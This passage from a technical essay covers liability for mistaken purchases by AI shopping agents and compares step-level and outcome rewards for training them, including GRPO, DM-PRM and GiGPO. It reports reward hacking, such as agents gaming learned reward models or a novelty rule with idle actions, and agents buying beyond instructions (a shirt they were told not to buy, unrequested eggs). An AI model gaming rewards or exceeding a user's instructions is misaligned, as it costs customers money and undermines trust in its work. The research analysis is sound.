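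In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes such a purchase as "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In her example, an agent booking a family holiday on a budget of 5,000 dollars buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The customer permitted the payment and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. Wagman writes that existing dispute procedures may offer a remedy but do not clearly establish who bears the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault.

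US law makes it hard to call the payment unauthorised. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the rules for bank accounts presume a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. A credit card payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which an agent that went beyond the customer's intent arguably had. Credit card law also lets customers dispute some purchases of goods, so the type of card matters, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports.

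Banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING have begun urging customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. The article also reports that the customer may be responsible for a purchase based on a misunderstanding. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. This caps the total loss but doesn't make each purchase more accurate.

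US contract law releases a buyer from a mistaken purchase only in narrow circumstances. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material, harmful effect, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A shop that receives an ordinary order for a black lamp has no reason to suspect that the customer wanted brass.

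American Express offers more protection. In April 2026 it announced a plan to cover customers for some agent errors, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*, and in November Kiplinger described it as the only credit card provider with such cover. Under the terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, which apply to its US credit cards, the agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it a statement of the intended purchase that the customer has authenticated. The purchase must differ from that statement, and the customer must first try to return the item where possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges. For a customer who meets these conditions, the loss on a non-refundable lamp could fall from 50 dollars to little more than the trouble of making a claim.

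The weakness is that whether a mistake qualifies depends on the statement of intent. If the statement specifies a brass lamp and the agent buys a black one, the purchase clearly deviates from it. But if the customer authenticates the statement on a final screen that already shows the black lamp, the purchase may match the recorded intent exactly, and the mistake may not qualify.

There is no agreement on who should pay in other cases. Wagman lists five candidates (the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the products and the payment company) and suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. A New York enforcement attorney told the panel covered by PYMNTS that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University,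 Google DeepMind and two other organisations have proposed a financial protection framework, arguing that nobody currently has to compensate the user. Until there are rules on who pays, a developer should set L to the customer's full loss, because using only the developer's own loss would make the agent buy far too readily.

### What payment records prove

Better records would settle some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what the user asked for and approved. Wagman points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the request correctly or acted in the user's interest.

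Records can also be accurate but not linked to each other. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the AI provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. None of these records links the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent general permission to check out weeks earlier, and the shop sees only that the permission is still valid.

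Fortune describes a remedy in which the AI provider turns the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as "no purchase". The user approves these limits before the agent starts. The provider signs a record that links the account, the agent and the task, and the systems involved check the limits before each action. This would have blocked the shirt order, but it would help with the lamp only if the limits included "brass" and the shop's system could check the finish.

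The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, covers part of this. It would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that authority. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

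### How agents ask for confirmation

ChatGPT Wallet currently requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the procedure. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment only after this approval. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

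Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected agents, at first, to notify the customer to approve the payment for most purchases. The consumer organisation Which? explains that British payment rules require active consent at the point of sale, which is largely why fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in Britain.

According to Constantin, OpenAI expects this to change, with users handing purchases over entirely within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman argues that users should eventually stop having to approve every purchase, because an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button. Her argument goes too far when mistakes are expensive. If each interruption costs 2 dollars, then under the rule above the agent should ask about a non-refundable lamp unless it is at least 96% sure. Her own proposal is closer to this rule, since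 it would let users set conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

Asking a user to approve a purchase takes a few seconds of their time and can also make them miss an offer. KSL tested an Amazon tool that buys a product when its price drops far enough. If the tool had to ask first, a user who was asleep could miss the lower price. Fang and colleagues object that checking every action by hand burdens users too much and limits what the agent can do alone. Checking only payments removes most of that burden, because a typical shopping trip has many clicks and one payment.

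Frequent questions may also make users less attentive, and a confirmation they don't read doesn't protect them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports on an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. According to the agent, it had put four cartons of 18 in "the cart you checked out". If that is true, the investor had a chance to catch the mistake and missed it.

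The agent could show the user's original request beside the order, point out anything that doesn't match or that it could not confirm, and state whether the seller accepts returns. For the lamp, it would tell the user that they asked for brass, the basket contains black and the sale is final. If it showed only a list of items and a total, the user would have to remember the request and find the difference themselves.

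## Whether step feedback makes training more reliable

A better-trained agent would have fewer doubtful purchases to ask about. Kim and colleagues argue that PRMs are "more reliable" than ORMs for training because step scores give a finer signal. They cite two studies of mathematics, and they left their own test with reinforcement learning to future work because of the computing it requires.

"Reliable" could mean that the reward model's scores are more accurate, that the trained policy performs better, or that training is less likely to go wrong. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

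### Training from outcomes with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm that needs only a final reward for each attempt. The policy attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A_i applies to the whole attempt, unlike the advantage of a single action. If two of eight attempts to buy the lamp succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

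GRPO then adjusts the policy to increase this objective:

average over i of min( w_i × A_i, clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × D

The ratio w_i is the attempt's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Raising this ratio increases the objective when A_i is positive and decreases it when A_i is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change the ratio by much more than ε in one update, and D penalises distance from a reference model.

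If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small number to it. Only the penalty D still affects the policy, and it contains no information about lamps. The table gives the chance that all 16 independent attempts in a group fail.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 16 fail |
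|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 3% |

Step scores could still separate these failures. An attempt that found a suitable lamp and selected black would score higher than one that never left the search page. This is a good reason to expect step feedback to help on hard tasks, if the scores are accurate.

### What the mathematics studies tested

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter model on written solutions, then repeatedly sampled new solutions, selected good ones and trained the model to imitate them. One version used the ORM to select the best of 96 complete solutions. Another used the PRM, trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions, to select the best of 96 candidates for each next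 step. A third used no reward model and kept solutions with the right final answer.

The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers. In the last two columns, the trained model wrote 96 solutions at test time.

| Training | One answer | Majority vote | Chosen with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Then final-answer checks | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
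| Then ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Then PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

The PRM had no clear advantage over the ORM, and did worse when the model gave only one answer. However, one method selected steps and the other selected whole solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer came from reasoning with at least one wrong step. The rate was 12.4% for a model that had seen only five worked examples and then trained on final-answer checks, even with an ORM choosing the solution. Using the ORM during training as well reduced the rate to 5.5%. For models that started from written solutions, it was 3.4% with ORM training and 3.8% with PRM training, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

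The ORM seems to have learned to recognise bad steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In shopping tasks, wrong reasoning can easily lead to the right purchase. An agent that never checks whether a lamp is dimmable may buy a dimmable one by luck, and a check of the final purchase then gives it full reward.

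*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When the resulting PRM chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of candidates tested. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

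The large PRM and ORM had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label them. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. However, the researchers kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, deliberately not training it with reinforcement learning, and they use "reliable" to describe the reward model. Their results are strong evidence for using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, but they do not test Kim and colleagues' claim about training a policy.

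The other study they cite, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), does test it. The researchers ran eight rollouts from each step and labeled the step good if at least one succeeded. Their PRM beat an ORM by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points when choosing among 256 finished solutions. They also trained two policies with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, giving a reward either after each step or only at the end. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

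| Policy and test | Before | ORM, reward at the end | PRM, reward after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The ORM alone provided more than 60% of each improvement. These results give Kim and colleagues' claim some support, but the gains are small and come from a subject where a wrong step does no harm. Uesato and colleagues found no such gain.

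### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with GRPO and simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and the required format. The version trained only this way improved its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The researchers had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a trained PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. They added that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and guiding search, and that the researchers' own failed attempt does not show that PRMs can't work in training.

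Steps are fairly easy to define for a web agent, because each click or typed query is a natural step. Judging a step is still hard, although a rule can check whether the basket contains a particular item, such as a brass lamp. Reward hacking is still a problem for agents. Choudhury saw an agent's success rate fall while its PRM scores kept rising.

That last objection also applies to trained ORMs, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks for the same reason. It did use trained reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek was therefore choosing between rules and learned scores as much as between scoring outcomes and scoring steps.

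*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that labelling costs and reward hacking have limited the use of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning. Researchers have turned to methods that calculate step rewards from outcomes. VinePPO, for example, replaces PPO's learned value model with rollouts, and TreeRL branches attempts at points where the model is uncertain and compares the branches. Others have modified GRPO to combine an advantage for the whole attempt with one for each step. These methods give feedback on individual steps without a separate PRM that the policy could exploit, but they still depend on a reliable check of the final outcome.

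### When outcomes contain enough information

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain conditions, a reward for every step provides only limited information beyond a final reward. In their setting, each action has a hidden reward, and the learner sees a fixed collection of attempts with only the total reward for each attempt.

The method is to look for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals. One total cannot show which step earned it, but many attempts that share some steps and differ in others can. The learner then fills in the missing step rewards and uses any algorithm designed for them. The resulting error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most about

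H^1.5 × √( C × log(M / δ) / N )

where H is the number of steps, N the number of attempts, M the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. The true reward function has to be among the M candidates.

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the new policy reaches a pair that the data don't contain, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

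Suppose an attempt consists of ten choices between two options, and the data come from an agent that chose at random. A policy that always picks the first option makes each of its choices twice as often as the random agent did, so C is 2, but it produces its complete sequence of choices 1,024 times as often. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals depends on the larger ratio, but Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough.

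A polynomial factor can still be large. For a fixed error, the number of attempts this bound requires grows as H³, so going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies it by 64.

C also depends on what counts as a state. In the example, it is 2 only if the state leaves out earlier choices. If the state is the full history, as Xi and colleagues define it for web agents, the last state and action identify the whole attempt, and C is 1,024. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak unless many histories can be treated as the same state.

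### Coverage after an irreversible action

Irreversible actions make good coverage harder to get. Suppose the task is to buy a flight, a hotel and a concert ticket, and the agent that produced the data chose the right flight in 2% of attempts and the right hotel in 2% of those. A policy that always gets both right reaches the ticket page with the correct bookings 2,500 times as often as that agent did. If the agent could have changed its bookings freely and had ten tries at each, it would have found the right flight in about 18% of attempts and the right hotel in about 18% of those, and the ratio would be about 30.

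A cautious developer may have no data from after the first payment, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about what a policy should do from that point on.

Step rewards recorded on the same attempts do not fix this, because they are also missing for states that no attempt reached. Step labels have an advantage only if someone can provide them without carrying out the action. For example, a person can mark a proposed purchase as wrong before the order is placed, but an outcome label is available only afterward. In a simulated shop, a developer can also start attempts from a saved state just after the correct flight purchase, which improves coverage for both kinds of feedback.

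### Results that favour step labels

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict Jia and colleagues. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyzes how well a final result can show whether an early step was good. This signal shrinks by a factor η with each later step, so the number of attempts required grows exponentially with the early step's distance from the end.

In one of Emadi's examples, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. The final test can assess steps up to about 47 stages back if η is 0.85, and about 72 if η is 0.90. These figures come from ln(N × Δ²) / ln(1/η), where N is the number of wafers and Δ² is the initial signal strength, here 0.2. Because N is inside a logarithm, testing ten times as many wafers adds only about 14 stages when η is 0.85.

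Running more attempts from the same starting point has limited value too. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, no number of them gives more information than ten independent attempts. This matters for GRPO, which relies on groups of such attempts.

An irreversible mistake may be easier to detect from outcomes than a reversible one. If spending a voucher on the wrong product makes success impossible, while keeping it leads to success 60% of the time, five attempts of each kind will usually reveal the difference. If opening the wrong page lowers the success rate only from 60% to 55%, because the agent normally goes back, detecting the difference takes hundreds of attempts. The voucher mistake becomes hard to detect only if later mistakes also ruin most of the attempts in which the agent keeps the voucher. Learning about the mistake from outcomes still requires attempts in which the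 agent wastes the voucher, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a customer's money.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, compares how much data step labels and outcome labels require to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, for a chain of n steps, outcome labels require roughly n / ln n times as much data as step labels, which is 6.7 times as much for 20 steps and 21.7 times as much for 100. This advantage for step labels exists only if different models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy. Otherwise, the amounts of data required differ by at most a constant factor.

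The theorem's two stated error bounds, one for each kind of label, differ only by a logarithmic factor, so they do not by themselves imply the n / ln n ratio. The experiment is more persuasive. On MATH problems averaging 14.3 steps, outcome labels required 4.8 times as much data as step labels. The predicted ratio was 5.4 without label noise and 4.1 with it. Like Lightman and colleagues' result, this finding is about training a reward model. Guo expects the same saving when a policy learns from step rewards, but supports this with an analogy instead of a separate proof.

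| Work | What the learner has to produce | Main assumption | Cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A policy | The data cover the states and actions the policy will use | At most polynomial in the number of steps |
| Emadi | A judgement of one early step | Every later step blurs the signal | Exponential in the distance from the end |
| Guo | A verifier of finished reasoning | Different reasoning can lead to the same answers | About n / ln n times as much data |

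These results are compatible. Guo's ratio is smaller than n, so it fits within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow. The exponential growth does not fit, but Emadi explains that coverage in that setting worsens exponentially as the process gets longer, so C is no longer bounded. In practice, a developer's choice between outcome rewards and step labels depends on how often the training attempts reach the states that a good agent would reach. Short tasks in a simulator with many successes favour outcome rewards. Step labels could save the most data on long tasks with several payments and few successes.

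### The step rewards already in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with an ORM does not treat every action in an attempt alike when several attempts share the same beginning, although it appears to. Suppose four attempts start from the results page. Two open lamp A, then one selects brass and succeeds while the other selects black and fails. The other two open lamp B and fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have an advantage of −0.58.

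The click on lamp A appears in one success and one failure, so it receives both advantages, which average 0.58. This is the same as giving the click a reward of 0.5, the average result of the attempts that contain it, before subtracting the group mean. Selecting brass gets 1.73, while selecting black and opening lamp B each get −0.58. GRPO has in effect estimated the value of each click from rollouts, without a PRM.

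The proof assumes that each batch produces a single update and that every token counts equally in the average. It also requires the attempts to begin with exactly the same text. When Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on mathematics, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts had no shared beginning. A web agent that writes out its reasoning before each click may share less, because two attempts can reach the same page after writing different reasoning. These built-in step rewards also disappear when every attempt fails, since all the averages are then zero.

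The more attempts share a beginning, the more weight GRPO gives it. This can steer training away from a good path that starts the same way as several bad ones. Sullivan and Koller showed this with a small model that chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first move earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. Over the last 50 training steps, GRPO never took the best path. Their modified version, λ-GRPO, which divides each step's weight by the number of attempts that share it, took the best path 75% of the time.

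A shopping agent could face the same problem. If wrong purchases carry a penalty, the pages just before checkout lead to one very good result and several very bad ones. The agent may learn to avoid checkout before it learns to choose the right product finish.

On five sets of real mathematics problems, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on validation problems in less than half the training steps. The tests used only two small models, and λ-GRPO had a slightly lower average than GRPO in one of the four training set-ups.

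### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Adding step rewards may accidentally change what the agent is trying to achieve. If opening a promising lamp's page earns 0.3 each time, an agent can leave and reopen the page until it has made five visits and earned 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for buying the right lamp. Web-Shepherd's scores would cause a similar problem if a developer added them up, because an agent that had selected brass could collect about 0.7 for every further harmless click.

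Adding up correctness labels has a related weakness, because an agent can earn most of the available step reward and still buy the wrong lamp. In Emadi's example, each step of a 100-step process has a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time.

Potential-based shaping avoids changing the goal. The developer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and rewards each step for the change:

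F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ is the same one used for the ordinary reward. In this example, γ is 1, and the potential is 0.2 on the results page, 0.5 on the lamp's page, 0.9 with brass selected, 0.1 with black selected and 0 after the attempt ends. The table shows the combined rewards for two attempts.

| Step | Buying the brass lamp | Buying the black lamp |
|---|---|---|
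| Open the lamp's page | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Select a finish | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Buy | 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Every attempt receives its original reward minus 0.2, the potential of the starting page. The right purchase is still worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the best policy is unchanged even if the potentials are badly chosen. Opening a page and going back earns 0.3 and then −0.3, so repeating it adds no reward.

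If the potential is the value of each state under some fixed policy, and the shop always responds the same way, the combined reward for a step equals that policy's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Using values directly as step rewards can lead to a worse policy, for much the same reason that repeated page visits did.

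Shaping helps only if the training algorithm uses the rewards step by step, as PPO can. If a developer sums the rewards for each attempt and passes the total to GRPO, the shift of −0.2 disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages don't change and a group of failures still provides no signal.

The potential must also be zero at the end of every attempt. Suppose a wrong purchase has a true reward of −0.5 and giving up has a reward of 0, but a PRM assigns a potential of 0.9 to the finished wrong order and 0.2 to the abandoned search. If the starting potential is 0.2, the wrong order earns −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.2, while giving up earns 0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The agent would learn to buy the wrong lamp instead of stopping. With both final potentials set to zero, giving up is again better by 0.5. The penalty for a bad purchase therefore belongs in the final reward, because a correctly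 used potential cancels out and cannot act as a penalty.

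## Training shopping agents with step rewards

Potential-based shaping leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Recent methods for training shopping agents instead add a score for each step directly to the advantage, which is simpler but does not guarantee this. The agent may then learn to avoid buying, because early in training other kinds of action score better on average.

### Asking a general model about each step

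*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) presents DM-PRM, a PRM that needs no step labels or training of its own. Its scorer is Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. After each attempt, Jev receives the instruction, a log of the actions and resulting pages, and one question per step. For WebShop, the question is whether the step brought the agent closer to buying a product that fits the instruction.

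The formula turns each probability p into a credit c and adds it to the advantage from the final outcome:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A = A_outcome + w × c

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all steps in all attempts at the same task, and w is a weight. The lower limit of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large credits when all steps score about the same. With GRPO, only c differs between the steps of an attempt.

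The credit also provides a signal when every attempt at an instruction fails, as happened for 14 of the 16 instructions in the first round of WebShop training. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, made eight attempts at each of 16 instructions per round, for 150 rounds. GRPO alone succeeded in 59.1% of 500 test episodes, and GRPO with DM-PRM succeeded in 72.2%. Scoring cost about four cents per round.

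### Why the agent began to avoid buying

The 72.2% figure comes from a modified formula, because the original taught the agent to buy less. The table shows the average score for each kind of action in the first round, before any training.

| Kind of action | Average score |
|---|---|
| Go back to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |
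| All steps | 0.20 |

Buying is the only way to succeed, but an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong products, so its purchases score badly. Searching scores well above the common mean, so the formula rewards it. In a pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds. The credit also applies only to the step that earned it, so an agent can collect credit for good searches without ever buying anything.

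The modified formula replaces μ with the average score of steps of the same kind, which compares purchases only with other purchases. Suppose all eight attempts at the lamp task end in a purchase. The right one scores 0.90 and the seven wrong ones score 0.04 each, so the average purchase scores about 0.15. If the mean over all steps is 0.20 and σ is 0.25, the credits are:

| Purchase | Compared with all steps | Compared with purchases |
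|---|---|---|
| The right one | +2.80 | +3.01 |
| Each wrong one | −0.64 | −0.43 |
| Sum over all eight | −1.68 | 0 |

The right purchase gets a large positive credit either way. But with the common mean, the credits for all purchases add up to a negative number, so training discourages buying in general. Comparing purchases only with each other teaches the agent which ones are better, and the agent learns whether to buy at all from the final outcome.

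Suppose all eight purchases are wrong and score 0.04. Using the common mean gives each purchase −0.64 and an average search +1.04, while the modified formula gives each purchase 0.

The household tasks in ALFWorld did not need this change because the actions that complete them, such as taking or heating an object, already scored above the mean. A developer can check for the problem by calculating these averages in the first round, before updating the policy.

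An agent is sometimes right to buy less often. It should buy the non-refundable lamp from the earlier example only if it is at least 71% sure that the lamp is the right one, so an agent that usually picks the wrong lamp should hold back. But the common mean is a poor way to teach this, because it discourages buying equally, whatever the seller's returns policy. It also gives the agent less practice at buying in a simulator, where wrong purchases are free. A developer has more control with the modified formula and a separate penalty for wrong purchases in the final reward.

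### How the shopping trips ended

Fan, Zheng and colleagues also sorted the test episodes by how they ended. They added DM-PRM to two other training methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same page, while GraphGPO builds a graph of the pages visited and credits steps by their distance from success. The last column uses the earlier amounts for a non-refundable lamp, a gain of 20 dollars for a right purchase and a loss of 50 dollars for a wrong one.

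| Training method | Right purchase | Right product, wrong options or price | Wrong product | No purchase | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.1% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 4.7% | −$6.30 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.2% | 8.1% | 12.5% | 7.2% | $4.10 |
| GiGPO | 66.1% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 5.5% | −$1.00 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 69.6% | 10.3% | 19.2% | 0.9% | −$0.80 |
| GraphGPO | 73.8% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 7.3% | $5.30 |
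| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 75.9% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 7.9% | $7.00 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from choosing the right product. With DM-PRM, 78% of the agent's purchases were right, compared with 62% without it. The 78% average is above the 71% threshold for a non-refundable lamp, although many individual purchases would still have a lower chance of being right than the threshold requires.

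GiGPO raised the agent's success rate, but wrong purchases of both types combined also rose, from 28.4% to 29.5% of episodes, because the agent almost stopped leaving the shop without buying. The higher success rate therefore does not reduce the risk for a customer who cannot return a wrong purchase.

The gain over GRPO is also the only one that is large compared with the variation between training runs. DM-PRM's 3.5-point gain over GiGPO could easily be chance, because the GiGPO runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The GraphGPO rows are hard to compare with the others because those agents saw clearer pages, with buttons marked and earlier clicks listed.

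### Known outcomes and familiar instructions

DM-PRM's scorer receives a log whose last line includes the outcome of the attempt, and the WebShop question includes an instruction to use that outcome. In one pair of example attempts, the right purchase scored above 0.9 and the wrong one below 0.1, but the scorer could have produced these scores from the last line alone.

The researchers checked ALFWorld for this problem and found that the kind of action explained 39% of the variation in scores, while the outcome explained 7%. They report no similar check for WebShop purchases. The scorer is useful in training, where the outcome is already known, but these results do not show that it could judge a basket before payment. To find out, a developer would have to remove the outcome from the log and test the scorer again.

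The agent had also seen 91% of the test instructions in training, because the standard training code shuffles the instructions differently for training and testing. The researchers believe that published results from the same code have this problem too. On 500 instructions that the agent never saw in training, success rose from 69.2% with GRPO to 77.0% with DM-PRM. This gain of 7.8 points is smaller than the 13.1 points on the standard test, and it comes from one training run per method. The new instructions still involve some of the same products as the training instructions, since this version of the shop has only 1,000 products. The researchers had also used held-out instructions in the pilot runs for choosing the weight and the comparison.

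The policy is very small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger policy would make fewer of the obvious mistakes that the scorer corrects, so the gain might shrink. Its purchases might also be better from the start, in which case the common mean would do less to discourage buying.

### Replacing the scorer with a simple rule

Much of DM-PRM's benefit could come from discouraging useless clicks, which a program can detect without a language model. To test this on ALFWorld, the researchers replaced the scorer with a rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or exactly repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The table shows success rates after 60 rounds, with one run per method.

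| Training method | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with the rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The agent learned to satisfy the rule by looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. These actions score 1 because they produce a new observation, but they rarely help with the task. Success rose briefly and then fell almost to the level of the untrained agent. With DM-PRM, these idle actions dropped from 23% of steps to 3%. A shopping agent could exploit the same rule by opening one product page after another.

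A rule can still help if its weight is small. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) combines a reward for useful exploration with a penalty for repeated or invalid steps, and tests the combination on ALFWorld and WebShop. A penalty of 1/40 of the success reward consistently improved results. At 1/100 it made no difference, and at 1/10 it made training unstable.

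DM-PRM is also sensitive to the weight w on its step credit. With w = 1 on WebShop, the step credit outweighed the outcome reward and the agent was slow to learn to buy, so the researchers used 0.3.

### Comparing actions from the same page

GiGPO uses outcomes to assign credit to each step, without a separate scorer. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) start eight attempts from the same state and look for pages that appear more than once. They then compare the actions the agent took from each of these pages. GRPO does something similar when attempts share a beginning, but GiGPO can also match pages the agent reached by different routes.

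Suppose one attempt opens the wrong lamp from the results page, goes back, opens the right lamp, selects brass and buys it. Another attempt clicks "next page" and eventually fails. GiGPO gives each action the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining. With a discount of 0.95 per step and a success reward of 1, the comparison is:

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Difference from the mean |
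|---|---|---|
| Open the right lamp | 0.95² ≈ 0.90 | +0.33 |
| Open the wrong lamp, then recover | 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Click "next page" and fail | 0 | −0.57 |

GiGPO adds this difference to the advantage for the whole attempt. One version first divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

Opening the wrong lamp gets only slightly less credit than opening the right one, because the agent recovered. This is reasonable for a reversible mistake. If the agent had bought the wrong lamp, it could not have gone back, and the reward would have been 0.

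In Feng and colleagues' tests on WebShop, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters had a success rate of 56.8% when trained with GRPO and 67.4% when trained with GiGPO. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 66.1% to 75.2%. GiGPO's extra calculation added less than a second to training rounds of about six minutes.

GiGPO works well in a simulated shop because exactly the same pages come up again. On a live site, changes in stock, advertisements or prices can make two visits to the same page look different. When no page repeats, GiGPO gives the same result as GRPO. Neither method gets a signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

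### Learning step rewards from pairs of attempts

Another approach trains the PRM during the policy's own training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call their version OPRL. They pair successful attempts with failed attempts at the same task. A second language model, which starts as a copy of the policy, learns to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The step reward compares this model with the policy that made the attempts:

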